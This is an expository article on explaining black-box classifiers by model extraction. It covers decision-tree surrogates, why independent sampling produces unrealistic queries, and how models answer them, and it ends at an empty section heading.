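# Off-distribution queries in black-box model extraction

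## Explaining a model by querying it

Many machine-learning models predict well but are hard for people to interpret. A neural network computes its predictions using thousands of numerical weights, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Such a model is a black box, a term that PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) uses for models whose internal workings are either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable. A person who cannot interpret a model can still run it, and the method in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) requires only the ability to give the model a chosen input and observe the output.

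Model extraction explains a black box by querying it. The analyst runs many artificial inputs through the black box, records the outputs and fits a simple, readable model, called the surrogate, to the results. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) gives "proxy" and "shadow" model as other names. The method assumes, as *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) states, that the surrogate approximates the logic of the black box, so a person can learn about the black box by studying the surrogate. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests.

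Using a readable model from the start would avoid the trouble, but such a model is often less accurate. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, the thesis that presents the extraction algorithm TREPAN, Craven (1996) compared neural networks with decision trees on 303 records of patients examined for heart disease. The networks correctly diagnosed 84.5% of unseen patients. Trees learned directly from the same records by C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, correctly diagnosed 74.6%. With extraction, users keep the network for making predictions and read the extracted tree only to understand the network.

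Reading an extracted tree can expose faults in the original model. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. The inputs included an invalid feature, the time until the cancer returned, which reveals the answer. They extracted ten trees of seven nodes each. The invalid feature appeared in all ten and was the first test in six.

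"Model extraction" also covers attacks in which an outsider queries someone else's model, often a commercial one, to copy it. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares such attacks by how many queries they need to reproduce a decision tree or random forest. The attacker wants a working copy, readable or not, from as few queries as possible. Someone who extracts a model to explain it needs a readable result and can usually make as many queries as they like.

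### The four steps

Extraction starts from a trained black box and, in most cases, its training records.

1. Draw queries. A query is an artificial input, complete with a value for every feature (an age, a blood pressure, a cholesterol level), and it need not match any real person. The queries come from a query distribution, q. To obtain q, a method usually fits a statistical description to the training records, the instance model, and generates new inputs from it.
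2. Label the queries. The black box runs on each one and returns a class, such as "disease" or "no disease".
3. Fit the surrogate. A learning algorithm receives the queries with their labels and builds a tree that reproduces the labels as well as it can.
4. Score the surrogate. The analyst runs the tree and the black box on inputs that played no part in the fitting and counts how often they agree.

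Craven relabels even the training records with the network's own classifications and treats those as ground truth, because the object of study is the network, not the disease. The fitting therefore does not use the true diagnoses, and no answer from the network can count as wrong during extraction.

Querying the black box on every possible input might work for a handful of yes-or-no features, but most problems have too many inputs. One of Craven's tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on, from 57 positions in a sequence. With four possible letters at each position, there are 4⁵⁷ possible inputs, about 2 × 10³⁴. A feature measured on a continuous scale has no finite list of values, so some selection is unavoidable there too. Craven considers it reasonable to spread queries evenly over all possible inputs if someone wants the tree to agree with the network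 equally well everywhere. He chose instead to concentrate queries where real cases are likely to fall, because a tree small enough to read often cannot match a network everywhere.

### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree classifies a case by testing its features from the top of the tree down. Each internal node tests a feature, such as whether work experience is 10 years or less, and sends the case left or right. A leaf is a node with no test, and a case that reaches one receives the class attached to it.

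The learning algorithm builds the tree by choosing splits one at a time. It needs a measure of how mixed the labels at a node are, and a common one is Gini impurity. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the node's cases that carry each label, then

Gini impurity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …).

*A Simple Explanation of Gini Impurity* describes impurity as the probability of misclassifying a randomly chosen case in a node if one assigns its label at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs there. Impurity is 0 when all the cases in the node have the same label. With two labels, its maximum is 0.5, when they are evenly mixed.

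Suppose a black box approves or refuses loans, and an analyst has put 100 queries to it. It approved 60 and refused 40, so the impurity at the top of the tree is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. The algorithm now compares candidate splits. For each it averages the impurity of the two sides, weighted by the number of cases on each, and subtracts the result from 0.48. The difference is the gain. Here are two invented candidates, each of which happens to divide the queries 50 to 50:

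| Split | Left side (impurity) | Right side (impurity) | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience ≤ 10 years | 15 approved, 35 refused (0.42) | 45 approved, 5 refused (0.18) | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Age ≤ 40 | 25 approved, 25 refused (0.50) | 35 approved, 15 refused (0.42) | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The algorithm chooses the split on experience. It then repeats the search within each half, over every feature and many thresholds, and gives each leaf the majority label of its cases. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it.

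Bastani and colleagues multiply this measure of a node's impurity by the probability that an input reaches the node, which makes gains comparable across the tree. They always expand the leaf that offers the largest gain, and stop when the tree reaches a preset size or no split brings any gain. Craven's trees use information gain, a related measure that replaces the squared shares with logarithms.

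### Why the training records run out

Each split in a tree divides the records between two branches, and the next split in each branch is based only on the records that reached it. With 1,000 records and perfectly even splits, each node holds 500 records after one split, then 250, 125, about 62 and, after the fifth, about 31. Real splits are seldom even, so some nodes hold far fewer. The data sets in this literature are also often smaller. Craven's heart-disease networks were trained on roughly 273 patients at a time, which leaves eight or nine per node after five even splits. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. Its training data had 384 features but only 404 patients, which leaves about 13 per node at the same depth.

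The choice of split is unreliable when it rests on few cases. A share near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when estimated from 31 cases, compared with 1.6 points from 1,000. The problem grows with the number of candidate features, since among 384 features some will probably separate a dozen patients neatly by luck. A tree that splits on such a feature is overfitting, which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a guide from a widely used programming library, lists first among the method's disadvantages. The usual remedy in ordinary learning is to stop early, for instance by requiring a minimum number of cases at each leaf, but this gives a cruder tree.

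Extraction offers another remedy, because the black box can label as many new inputs as the analyst generates. Craven set a minimum of 10,000 cases per node. If only 30 training records reach a node, the algorithm draws 9,970 queries that would also reach it, has the network label them, and chooses the split using all 10,000 cases. Bastani and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples per node for the diabetes forest.

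Their results suggest that the extra data help. As a baseline, they trained CART, another standard tree learner, on only the training records, labeled by the black box. They measured agreement with the black box by the F₁ score, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The trees trained with extra queries agreed better in every problem they tried. Among the classification tasks, the gap was widest for a random forest on prostate cancer data, the smallest data set, with 97 samples (0.900 against 0.818). The gap was small for a forest on 569 breast cancer samples (0.957 against 0.945).

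How a method obtains queries for a deep node also matters. The older "born-again" tree method draws from the whole query distribution and discards inputs that do not reach the node, so at a node that one query in 32 reaches, it discards 31 of every 32. Bastani and colleagues' method discards none because it draws only inputs that satisfy all the tests above the node, which requires a conditional distribution. They gave both methods the same instance model and extracted ten trees with each from the diabetes forest. With the sample size set at 20,000, two trees extracted by their method had the same test at 67% of nodes, compared with 25% for the born-again trees.

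### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

Age and years of work experience are a convenient pair of features, because the one limits the other. In the wage data that scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* uses as its example, the two are strongly correlated. Imagine 100 workers:

| | Under 15 years' experience | 15 years or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
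| Under 30 years old | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 or older | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values, shown in the table's four inner cells (30%, 0%, 20% and 50%). A marginal distribution describes one feature alone and appears in the table's margins. It is 30% and 70% for age, and 50% and 50% for experience. A conditional distribution describes one feature among cases where another has a known value. For example, about 71% of workers aged 30 or older (50 of 70) have at least 15 years' experience, while none of those under 30 do.

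One can always multiply a marginal by a conditional to get back the joint:

p(age, experience) = p(age) × p(experience given age).

Adding up the cells of the joint distribution gives the marginals, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. Changing the four inner cells to 20, 10, 30 and 40 leaves every total in the margins the same, even though the table now has ten workers under 30 with at least 15 years' experience. So only the inner cells show that young people lack long careers.

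Real cases come from a joint distribution over all the features, the data distribution p. No one knows p exactly; the training records are a sample from it, and the instance model is an attempt to describe it. Queries for a node deep in a tree must come from a conditional distribution, such as that of applicants with more than 10 years' experience who are 40 or younger. The instance model supplies these queries, so they can be no more realistic than the model itself.

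### Fidelity and accuracy

Two numbers describe how good a surrogate is. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same label as the black box, and accuracy is the share on which it gives the true label.

Craven's heart-disease trees had 96.0% fidelity to their networks and 83.2% accuracy, compared with the networks' 84.5%. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, exactly one model was right whenever a tree and its network disagreed. They disagreed on 4% of patients, with the network right on roughly 2.7% of all patients and the tree on 1.3%. A tree that diagnosed every patient correctly would have been a worse explanation of the network, because it would have agreed with the network only 84.5% of the time and reproduced none of its mistakes.

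Bastani and colleagues also conclude that a closer approximation is a better interpretation, even of a model that performs poorly. Their diabetes forest had an F₁ score of only 0.24 against the true outcomes, but a faithful tree is still useful because it can help show why the forest performed poorly. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that the black box performs well. A fidelity figure also doesn't mean much without the distribution of the inputs used to measure it. Craven measured his 96.0% on real patients held out for testing, and the same tree could score quite differently on artificial ones.

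### A label for every query

A random forest sends any row of numbers down each of its trees to a leaf, and a neural network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives. Unless someone has built in a check, neither can indicate that a row describes an impossible person. If the loan model is queried about a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, it will return "approve" or "refuse", as it would for anyone else. The tree learner gives that label the same weight as a label for a plausible applicant, and may choose a split because of it.

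More queries do not solve this problem. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the extracted tree converges with growing sample size to the tree that the greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. But those data come from the instance model, not from the world. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but if the instance model generates 20-year-olds with 30-year careers, the sample will also contain more of these impossible cases, and the black box will still answer queries about them.

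## How independent sampling creates cases that never occur

The simplest instance model is a list of marginal distributions, one for each feature. To generate a query, the algorithm picks an age from the ages in the training records, then a length of experience from the experience column without regard to the age it has just picked, and so on until every feature has a value. Craven's method works this way by default, although it re-estimates the marginals at some nodes of the tree. If x is a complete case with n features and pᵢ is the marginal distribution of feature i, independent sampling draws from

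q(x) = p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × pₙ(xₙ).

Among the 100 workers, 30% are under 30 and 50% have at least 15 years' experience. Multiplying the marginals gives these shares:

| Age and experience | Real workers | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, under 15 years | 30% | 15% |
| Under 30, 15 years or more | 0% | 15% |
| 30 or older, under 15 years | 20% | 35% |
| 30 or older, 15 years or more | 50% | 35% |

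About one query in seven describes a worker under 30 with at least 15 years' experience, a combination that no real worker in the table has. These queries take the place of others, so young workers with short careers make up only 15% of the queries, compared with 30% of the real cases.

Shuffling one column of a data table, a common step in measuring how much a model relies on a feature, also creates cases that never occur. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that each record then receives a value from that column's marginal distribution. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

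### Total correlation

A standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the data distribution p and the query distribution q, it is

KL(p‖q) = the average of ln[p(x) / q(x)] over real cases.

The ratio compares how often a case occurs in reality with how often the sampler produces it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Substituting the product of the marginals for q gives

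KL(p‖q) = the average of ln[p(x) / (p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ))] = H(x₁) + … + H(xₙ) − H(x₁, …, xₙ),

where H is the entropy, the average of −ln(probability), which measures how unpredictable a value is. This quantity is the total correlation, which *Topological Information Data Analysis* (2019) attributes to Watanabe. It is zero if and only if the features are independent, so independent sampling reproduces the data distribution only when there is no dependence to lose.

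For the workers, the total correlation is 0.3 ln(0.30/0.15) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.35), or about 0.27 nats. The empty cell adds nothing because the average covers only real cases.

The total correlation limits the share of queries that describe impossible cases, but it does not give the share of bad queries. If it equals T, at most 1 − e^(−T) of the queries can describe cases with zero probability under p. For the workers, the limit is 24% and the actual share is 15%. The limit does not cover queries that are possible but extremely rare, and there can be many of these.

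### Two correlated measurements

Take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose their correlation is r. For normal features, the total correlation is −½ ln(det C), where C is the matrix of correlations, as *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) derives. With two features the determinant is 1 − r², so

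KL(p‖q) = −½ ln(1 − r²).

At r = 0.9, this is 0.83 nats, so a typical real case is about 2.3 times as likely under the data distribution as under the query distribution.

Real cases form a narrow diagonal cloud, and independent draws form a round one. To see how much of the round cloud misses the narrow one, replace the two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Among real cases the sum has variance 1 + r = 1.9 and the difference has variance 1 − r = 0.1. Under independent sampling both have variance 1, so the difference varies about three times as widely as it should. The ellipse that holds 95% of real cases is

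sum²/1.9 + difference²/0.1 ≤ 5.99.

At its widest, this ellipse allows a difference of 0.77 in either direction. A standard normal value goes beyond that 44% of the time. The ellipse narrows towards its ends, so a few more draws miss it, and numerical integration puts the total at about 46%. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation r | Total correlation (nats) | Independent draws outside the 95% ellipse |
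|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 82% |

A query outside the ellipse is not necessarily absurd, since 5% of real cases also fall there. But at r = 0.9, about 18% of the draws fall outside even a larger ellipse that holds 99.99% of real cases.

One such query has a value of 1.5 for one feature and −1.5 for the other. Neither value is unusual alone, since about 13% of cases lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, but only about one real case in six billion is as far from the centre as this pair, measured by the ellipse's formula. Borgonovo and colleagues plot a similar example with two uniformly distributed features and a correlation of 0.95, where shuffling one feature moves points into areas far from any of the original data.

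### Categories split into yes/no features

Many models cannot use a category such as type of employment directly, so programmers convert it into yes/no features, one for each possible value. Under this one-hot encoding, a person with one of five employment types has "yes" for exactly one of the five features. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) distinguishes such strict, known dependencies from correlations of unknown extent, but independent sampling ignores both.

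Suppose that k categories are equally common. Each column then contains "yes" with probability 1/k. The chance that one particular column is "yes" and the other k − 1 are "no" is (1/k)(1 − 1/k)^(k−1), and there are k columns that could be the "yes". The chance that a query has exactly one "yes" is therefore

(1 − 1/k)^(k−1).

Suppose employment type has five categories, each encoded as a separate 0/1 column. If each column is sampled independently and set to 1 with probability 1/5, only 41% of queries (0.8⁴) are valid, meaning they have exactly one employment type. Another 33% have none, and 26% have two or more. With k categories and probability 1/k, the valid share falls towards 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. If the data contain three such groups of five, a query must be valid in all three, and only 7% are.

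Real categories are seldom equally common, but sampling columns independently at their real frequencies still produces few valid queries. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) lists the frequencies of 13 attributes in a South Korean travel survey of 1,066,319 people. Nine of the attributes, including age band, home type and commuting mode, have more than two categories. If someone one-hot encoded those nine and sampled every column independently at the published frequencies, only about one query in 1,200 would have exactly one value for each attribute.

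This fault is easy to avoid by drawing the category as a whole and encoding it afterwards. Craven's instance model stores a frequency for every value of a discrete feature, so a category kept in one column always has exactly one value. But different attributes are still drawn independently of each other. In the Korean survey, 60% of people hold a driving licence and 12.6% are aged 5 to 14. With independent draws, 7.5% of the queries would describe licensed drivers under 15.

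### More features, more loss

Weak dependence between pairs of features adds up as the number of features grows. If n normal features all have the same pairwise correlation r, the determinant of their correlation matrix is (1 − r)^(n−1) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.5, two features have a total correlation of 0.14 nats, five have 0.84, ten have 2.3 and twenty have 5.4. Independent sampling therefore loses about as much dependence with five features correlated at 0.5 as with two correlated at 0.9.

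When the features fall into groups that are independent of each other, the groups' total correlations add and their shares of acceptable queries multiply. For example, with five independent pairs of normal features, each correlated at 0.9 within the pair, about 77% of real cases lie inside all five 95% ellipses, compared with only 4.5% of independently sampled queries.

Sampling features independently can create cases that never occur when the features depend on each other. Records about people tend to have many dependent features, since age alone constrains schooling, work, income, marriage and health. Having more features does not by itself make the problem worse, because a feature that is independent of all the others adds nothing to the total correlation and can be correctly sampled from its marginal.

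### Impossible, unseen and rare queries

Off-distribution queries can be bad in three different ways.

- **Impossible.** Logic, law or the definitions of the features rule the combination out. Statisticians who work with tables of counts call such combinations structural zeros. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives the example of a three-year-old at secondary school, and *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) that of a deceased patient with a pulse. A record with two employment types in a one-hot group also belongs here.
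- **Possible but absent from the data.** The combination could have appeared in the training records and by chance did not. The usual names are random zero and sampling zero.
- **Merely rare.** The combination does occur, perhaps even in the training records, but independent sampling produces it far more often than reality does.

The empty cell in the workers' table includes both impossible and rare cases. A 20-year-old can't have 30 years' experience, but a 29-year-old who started work at 14 would have 15 years' experience and could be missing from a sample of 100. In the example with two normal features, the bad queries are all rare rather than impossible, because the normal density is positive everywhere.

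With more than a few features, many combinations missing from the training records still occur in the population. Tang and colleagues treated their whole survey as the population and drew a 5% sample. The sample contained 30,820 of the survey's 264,005 combinations of attributes, under 12%. Those combinations covered 56% of the people in the survey, so the other 44% had a combination that appeared nowhere in the sample. A black box trained on the sample would constantly be applied to such people, and an explanation of it ought to cover them.

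A low probability doesn't make a query bad, since even the full survey had only about four people per combination. We should instead compare how often the sampler produces a type of case with how often that type occurs in the world.

Whether a combination counts as impossible or only rare is also partly a matter of convention. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) mentions the assumption that children under 15 have no income. Some children earn money, but a modeller may still exclude children with an income.

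### Uniform sampling compared with marginals

Uniform sampling draws each feature independently and gives every allowed value the same chance. Like sampling from marginals, it discards the dependence between features, but it also discards the shape of each marginal. It keeps only each feature's list of possible values or, for a continuous feature, its range.

The KL divergence separates the two losses. For any sampler that draws features independently, from distributions u₁, u₂ and so on,

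KL(p‖u) = total correlation + KL(p₁‖u₁) + … + KL(pₙ‖uₙ).

Using the true marginals makes every term after the total correlation zero, so by this measure they are the best choice for any independent sampler. Better estimates of the marginals cannot reduce the total correlation itself. Uniform sampling puts 25% of the queries about the workers in the empty cell, compared with 15% under the true marginals, and raises the divergence from 0.27 to 0.36 nats. For a one-hot group of five, it lowers the share of valid queries from 41% to 16%.

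Uniform sampling works much worse when a feature is skewed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that an evenly spaced grid can produce unrealistic values of a skewed feature even when that feature is independent of the others. Suppose that nearly everyone in a data set earns less than 200,000 a year and one person earns 10 million. If incomes were drawn uniformly between zero and 10 million, 98% of the queries would have an income above 200,000.

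Garrido and colleagues compared both kinds of sampler on a Danish travel survey. They looked for combinations that appeared in held-out test records but not in the training records, and counted how many combinations absent from the test records each sampler generated for every one it recovered. As a yardstick they used a WGAN, a neural network trained to generate realistic records. The table gives each sampler's count as a multiple of the network's, with 200,000 draws per sampler:

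| Features | Possible combinations | Marginals | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,801 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 million | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 830 million | 23 | 1,705 |

With two features, the towns where trips began and ended, the samplers performed almost equally well. With seven, sampling from the marginals was much better than sampling uniformly, but still 23 times worse than the network. These figures overstate the number of impossible cases, because the test set had only 14,054 people and many combinations missing from it must be real. The uniform sampler's figure of 1,705 is also unreliable, because it must have recovered very few real combinations among 830 million possibilities.

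### Why checking one feature at a time finds nothing

An analyst who suspects the queries might compare them with the training records column by column, but each column will match closely. Summing the product of the marginals over every feature except one gives that feature's marginal, so the queries and the real cases have the same average, range and histogram of ages, apart from sampling error. If the queries were made by shuffling each column of the training records, the match is exact, because shuffling only changes the order of the values.

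Checking pairs of features works better than checking each feature alone. A scatter plot of age against experience would show the young workers with long careers. But the diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used have 384 features, which makes 73,536 pairs to check.

Checking every pair of features can still miss impossible queries. For example, a corridor lamp may have a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the lamp is also on half the time, and any two of the three features are independent. Queries that sample each feature independently therefore match the real distribution on every pair. But the two switches together determine the lamp, so half of the queries describe a state the circuit cannot be in. The total correlation is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it in the three-way combination.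 Tang and colleagues also warn that agreement on single features and pairs can be misleading when data have many features.

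## What the black box answers, and how its answers mislead a tree

### Training covers only the cases that occur

A learning algorithm fits a model by reducing its errors on the training records. For N records with inputs x₁ to x_N and true outcomes y₁ to y_N, it searches for a function f with a small average loss,

average loss = [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_N, f(x_N))] / N,

where L measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. An input that never occurs has no term in this sum. Two models that agree on every real case therefore have the same loss, whatever they return elsewhere.

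Suppose a loan form asks the same yes/no question in three places and each applicant answers it the same way every time, so that features a, b and c are always equal. A fourth feature, z, records whether the application number is odd, which is effectively a fair coin flip. Four yes/no features have 16 combinations, but only four of these occur (a shared "yes" or "no", with z either way). If the model must approve exactly the applicants who answered "yes", its output is fixed on those four combinations but can be anything on the other 12, so 2¹², or 4,096, different functions get a perfect score.

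Testing on held-out records can't distinguish these functions, because real records contain only the same four combinations. This situation is called underspecification, and it is the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates it by training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that good results on familiar data are not a reliable basis for choosing a model to use on unfamiliar data.

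The output on the free combinations is still not random, because the choice of learning algorithm largely determines what a black box returns for an off-distribution query. Neural networks could in principle represent almost any function, but *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, constrains which one they learn. A developer can also deceive an audit that relies on artificial inputs by making the model behave differently on them than on real ones.

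### Trees and forests

A regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class, returns the average outcome of the training records in the leaf that a case reaches. A regression forest averages its trees' predictions, so its own prediction is always a weighted average of training outcomes, and *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes that it can never leave their range. The paper's example is a forecast of corn yields that includes years hotter and drier than any in the training data.

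A forest's prediction stops changing with a feature beyond the last split on that feature. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) shows this with a forest that predicts a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. It varied one input at a time for two planets that were not in the training data. For TOI-163 b, the predicted radius was the same at every stellar temperature below 4,500 K, including temperatures outside the training range. *Progression* (2024) ran simulations that went well beyond the range of the training data. An ordinary forest performed worst of four methods in every scenario because it predicts constants there.

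Sampling each feature independently rarely produces values outside that feature's range, so the off-distribution queries mostly fall in gaps between the data. Every tree has a leaf that covers such a gap, and the leaf's average comes from records elsewhere in the leaf.

If young applicants with short careers were refused in the training records and older ones with long careers were approved, a tree can separate the two groups by age or by experience. Both kinds of tree are right about every real applicant, but they disagree about a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. A tree that splits on age will refuse this applicant, and one that splits on experience will approve. The forest's answer therefore depends on how many of its trees happened to split on each feature.

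Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, mapped this effect. They generated 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. They used a Gaussian copula, which links features without changing their marginals, to give the two a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no influence on it. They trained a forest on these data and repeated the process 100 times.

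Where there were data, the forests' predictions rose with x₁ and hardly changed with x₂, as they should. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both. Random forests usually consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so many splits use x₂ only because it is correlated with x₁. When x₁ is high and x₂ is low, such a split can send the query to records where both are low, and the tree returns a low average although the true outcome is high.

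### Neural networks and linear models

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the space of inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the network's output changes linearly as an input moves in a straight line far from the data.

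Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network approaches a linear function along any direction from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In their experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. For example, a network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 might continue past 3 at the curve's final slope of 6. At x = 6 it would return 27 instead of 36.

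Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one feature constant or restricted some features to positive values, networks often extrapolated even linear functions wrongly. They connect this to training data that lack some combinations of features, such as a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The loan form is an extreme case of this, since its data don't vary at all in the direction that separates a from b.

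Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested a network with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. Its predictions diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. These results concern inputs far outside the data, but a query in a gap between two correlated features may be quite near the data. Hooker and Mentch examined that case by training 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on their two-feature data. The networks differed from each other much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal where the data lay, so any one network's output in the corners depended partly on chance.

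A linear model applies one formula everywhere, so its accuracy away from the data depends on whether the data determined its coefficients. Plenty of records will determine them even when two features are correlated at 0.9. But if three features a, b and c are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (3, −1, −1) then give identical predictions for every real applicant, but for an artificial applicant with a = 0 and b = c = 1, the first set gives 0 and the second gives −2.

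Adding interaction terms, which multiply features together, makes linear models much less stable. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted such a model to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records. It predicted unseen house values better than their neural network or random forest did, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.92. One house had a value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), and the model predicted 6.0. Calculating Shapley values also mixes feature values from different records, and in that calculation the same model gave an altered version of this house a value of about −1,000, a failure that its accuracy on real houses did not reveal.

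### Confidence is a poor warning

Many classifiers return a confidence with each label, and an analyst might hope to discard the queries on which it is low. For a ReLU network, the straight-line behaviour works against this. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, usually by the softmax function. With two classes and a difference d between their scores, the confidence in the higher one is

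1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A score difference, d, of 2, 4 or 8 gives a confidence of 88%, 98% or 99.97%. If the scores grow linearly at different rates, d grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always give high-confidence predictions that far from the data.

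That result is weaker for model extraction queries. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs have a bounded range, and independent sampling normally keeps every feature within its range. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) also gives evidence in the other direction, reporting that predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess possible without seeing any input. The paper also cites earlier work in which networks tended to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

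Even if confidence falls on average, some off-distribution queries will still receive confident labels. Rocha and colleagues found that ensembles of networks, in which disagreement is commonly treated as a warning, could be confidently wrong on distant inputs. A forest's confidence is the share of its trees that vote for a class, and this can be high in a region with no training data if most trees happened to split on the same feature. Basic extraction passes only the label to the tree learner, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%.

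### What shuffling does to importance scores

The best evidence on how these answers distort an explanation comes from permutation importance, which scores a feature by how much the model's error rises when an analyst shuffles that feature's column. This is independent sampling applied to one feature. If xⱼ is the shuffled feature and x₋ⱼ stands for all the others, the altered records come from

q(x) = pⱼ(xⱼ) × p(x₋ⱼ),

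which keeps the dependence among the other features but breaks every tie to xⱼ. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In gamma-ray astronomy, one feature of a recorded event is the logarithm of its size divided by its width times its length. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns about shuffling such features, because the new values no longer fit the formula that defines them.

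To measure the distortion, Hooker and Mentch needed data for which they knew the right answer. They generated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and calculated the outcome as

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise,

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x₁ and x₂ were ever correlated, at either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations, they trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 records, and ranked the features by permutation importance. The first five features have equal coefficients and should tie, below x₉ and x₁₀.

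With no correlation, all three models ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network both ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and frequently above x₉, even though x₉ has a larger coefficient. The linear model's ranking did not change. This agrees with a theorem in the paper that a fitted linear model's expected permutation score for a feature depends only on the feature's coefficient and spread, whatever the correlations. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

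In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that they tied with x₈ and their correct average rank was 4, counting from the least important. They tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation above zero inflated the two features' ranks. Larger samples removed this inflation when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, they lowered the average rank without ever bringing it below 5.

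Extrapolation explains why x₂ can look important when it has no influence, but in this experiment both correlated features have real and equal effects, and both gain importance. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the trees split on these features more often because the records' concentration along the diagonal strengthens their joint signal.

The later version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, keeps these simulations and adds one in which the model is retrained after the shuffling, so that no model has to extrapolate. Hooker, Mentch and Siyu Zhou added noise features, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the ten original features but otherwise unrelated to the outcome, and tested whether these significantly improved prediction. A sound test would give a false positive about 5% of the time. Shuffling the noise features and retraining gave rates well above 5% in many settings, while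 replacing them with draws from the correct conditional distribution kept the rate near 5%. Losing the dependence between features can therefore mislead an analyst even without extrapolation.

Both versions also include a real example, a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by the usual permutation score but low when the model was retrained after shuffling. The example shows that the choice of method matters, but not which score is right, because the true ranking is unknown and the two scores measure somewhat different things.

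### Later replications and objections

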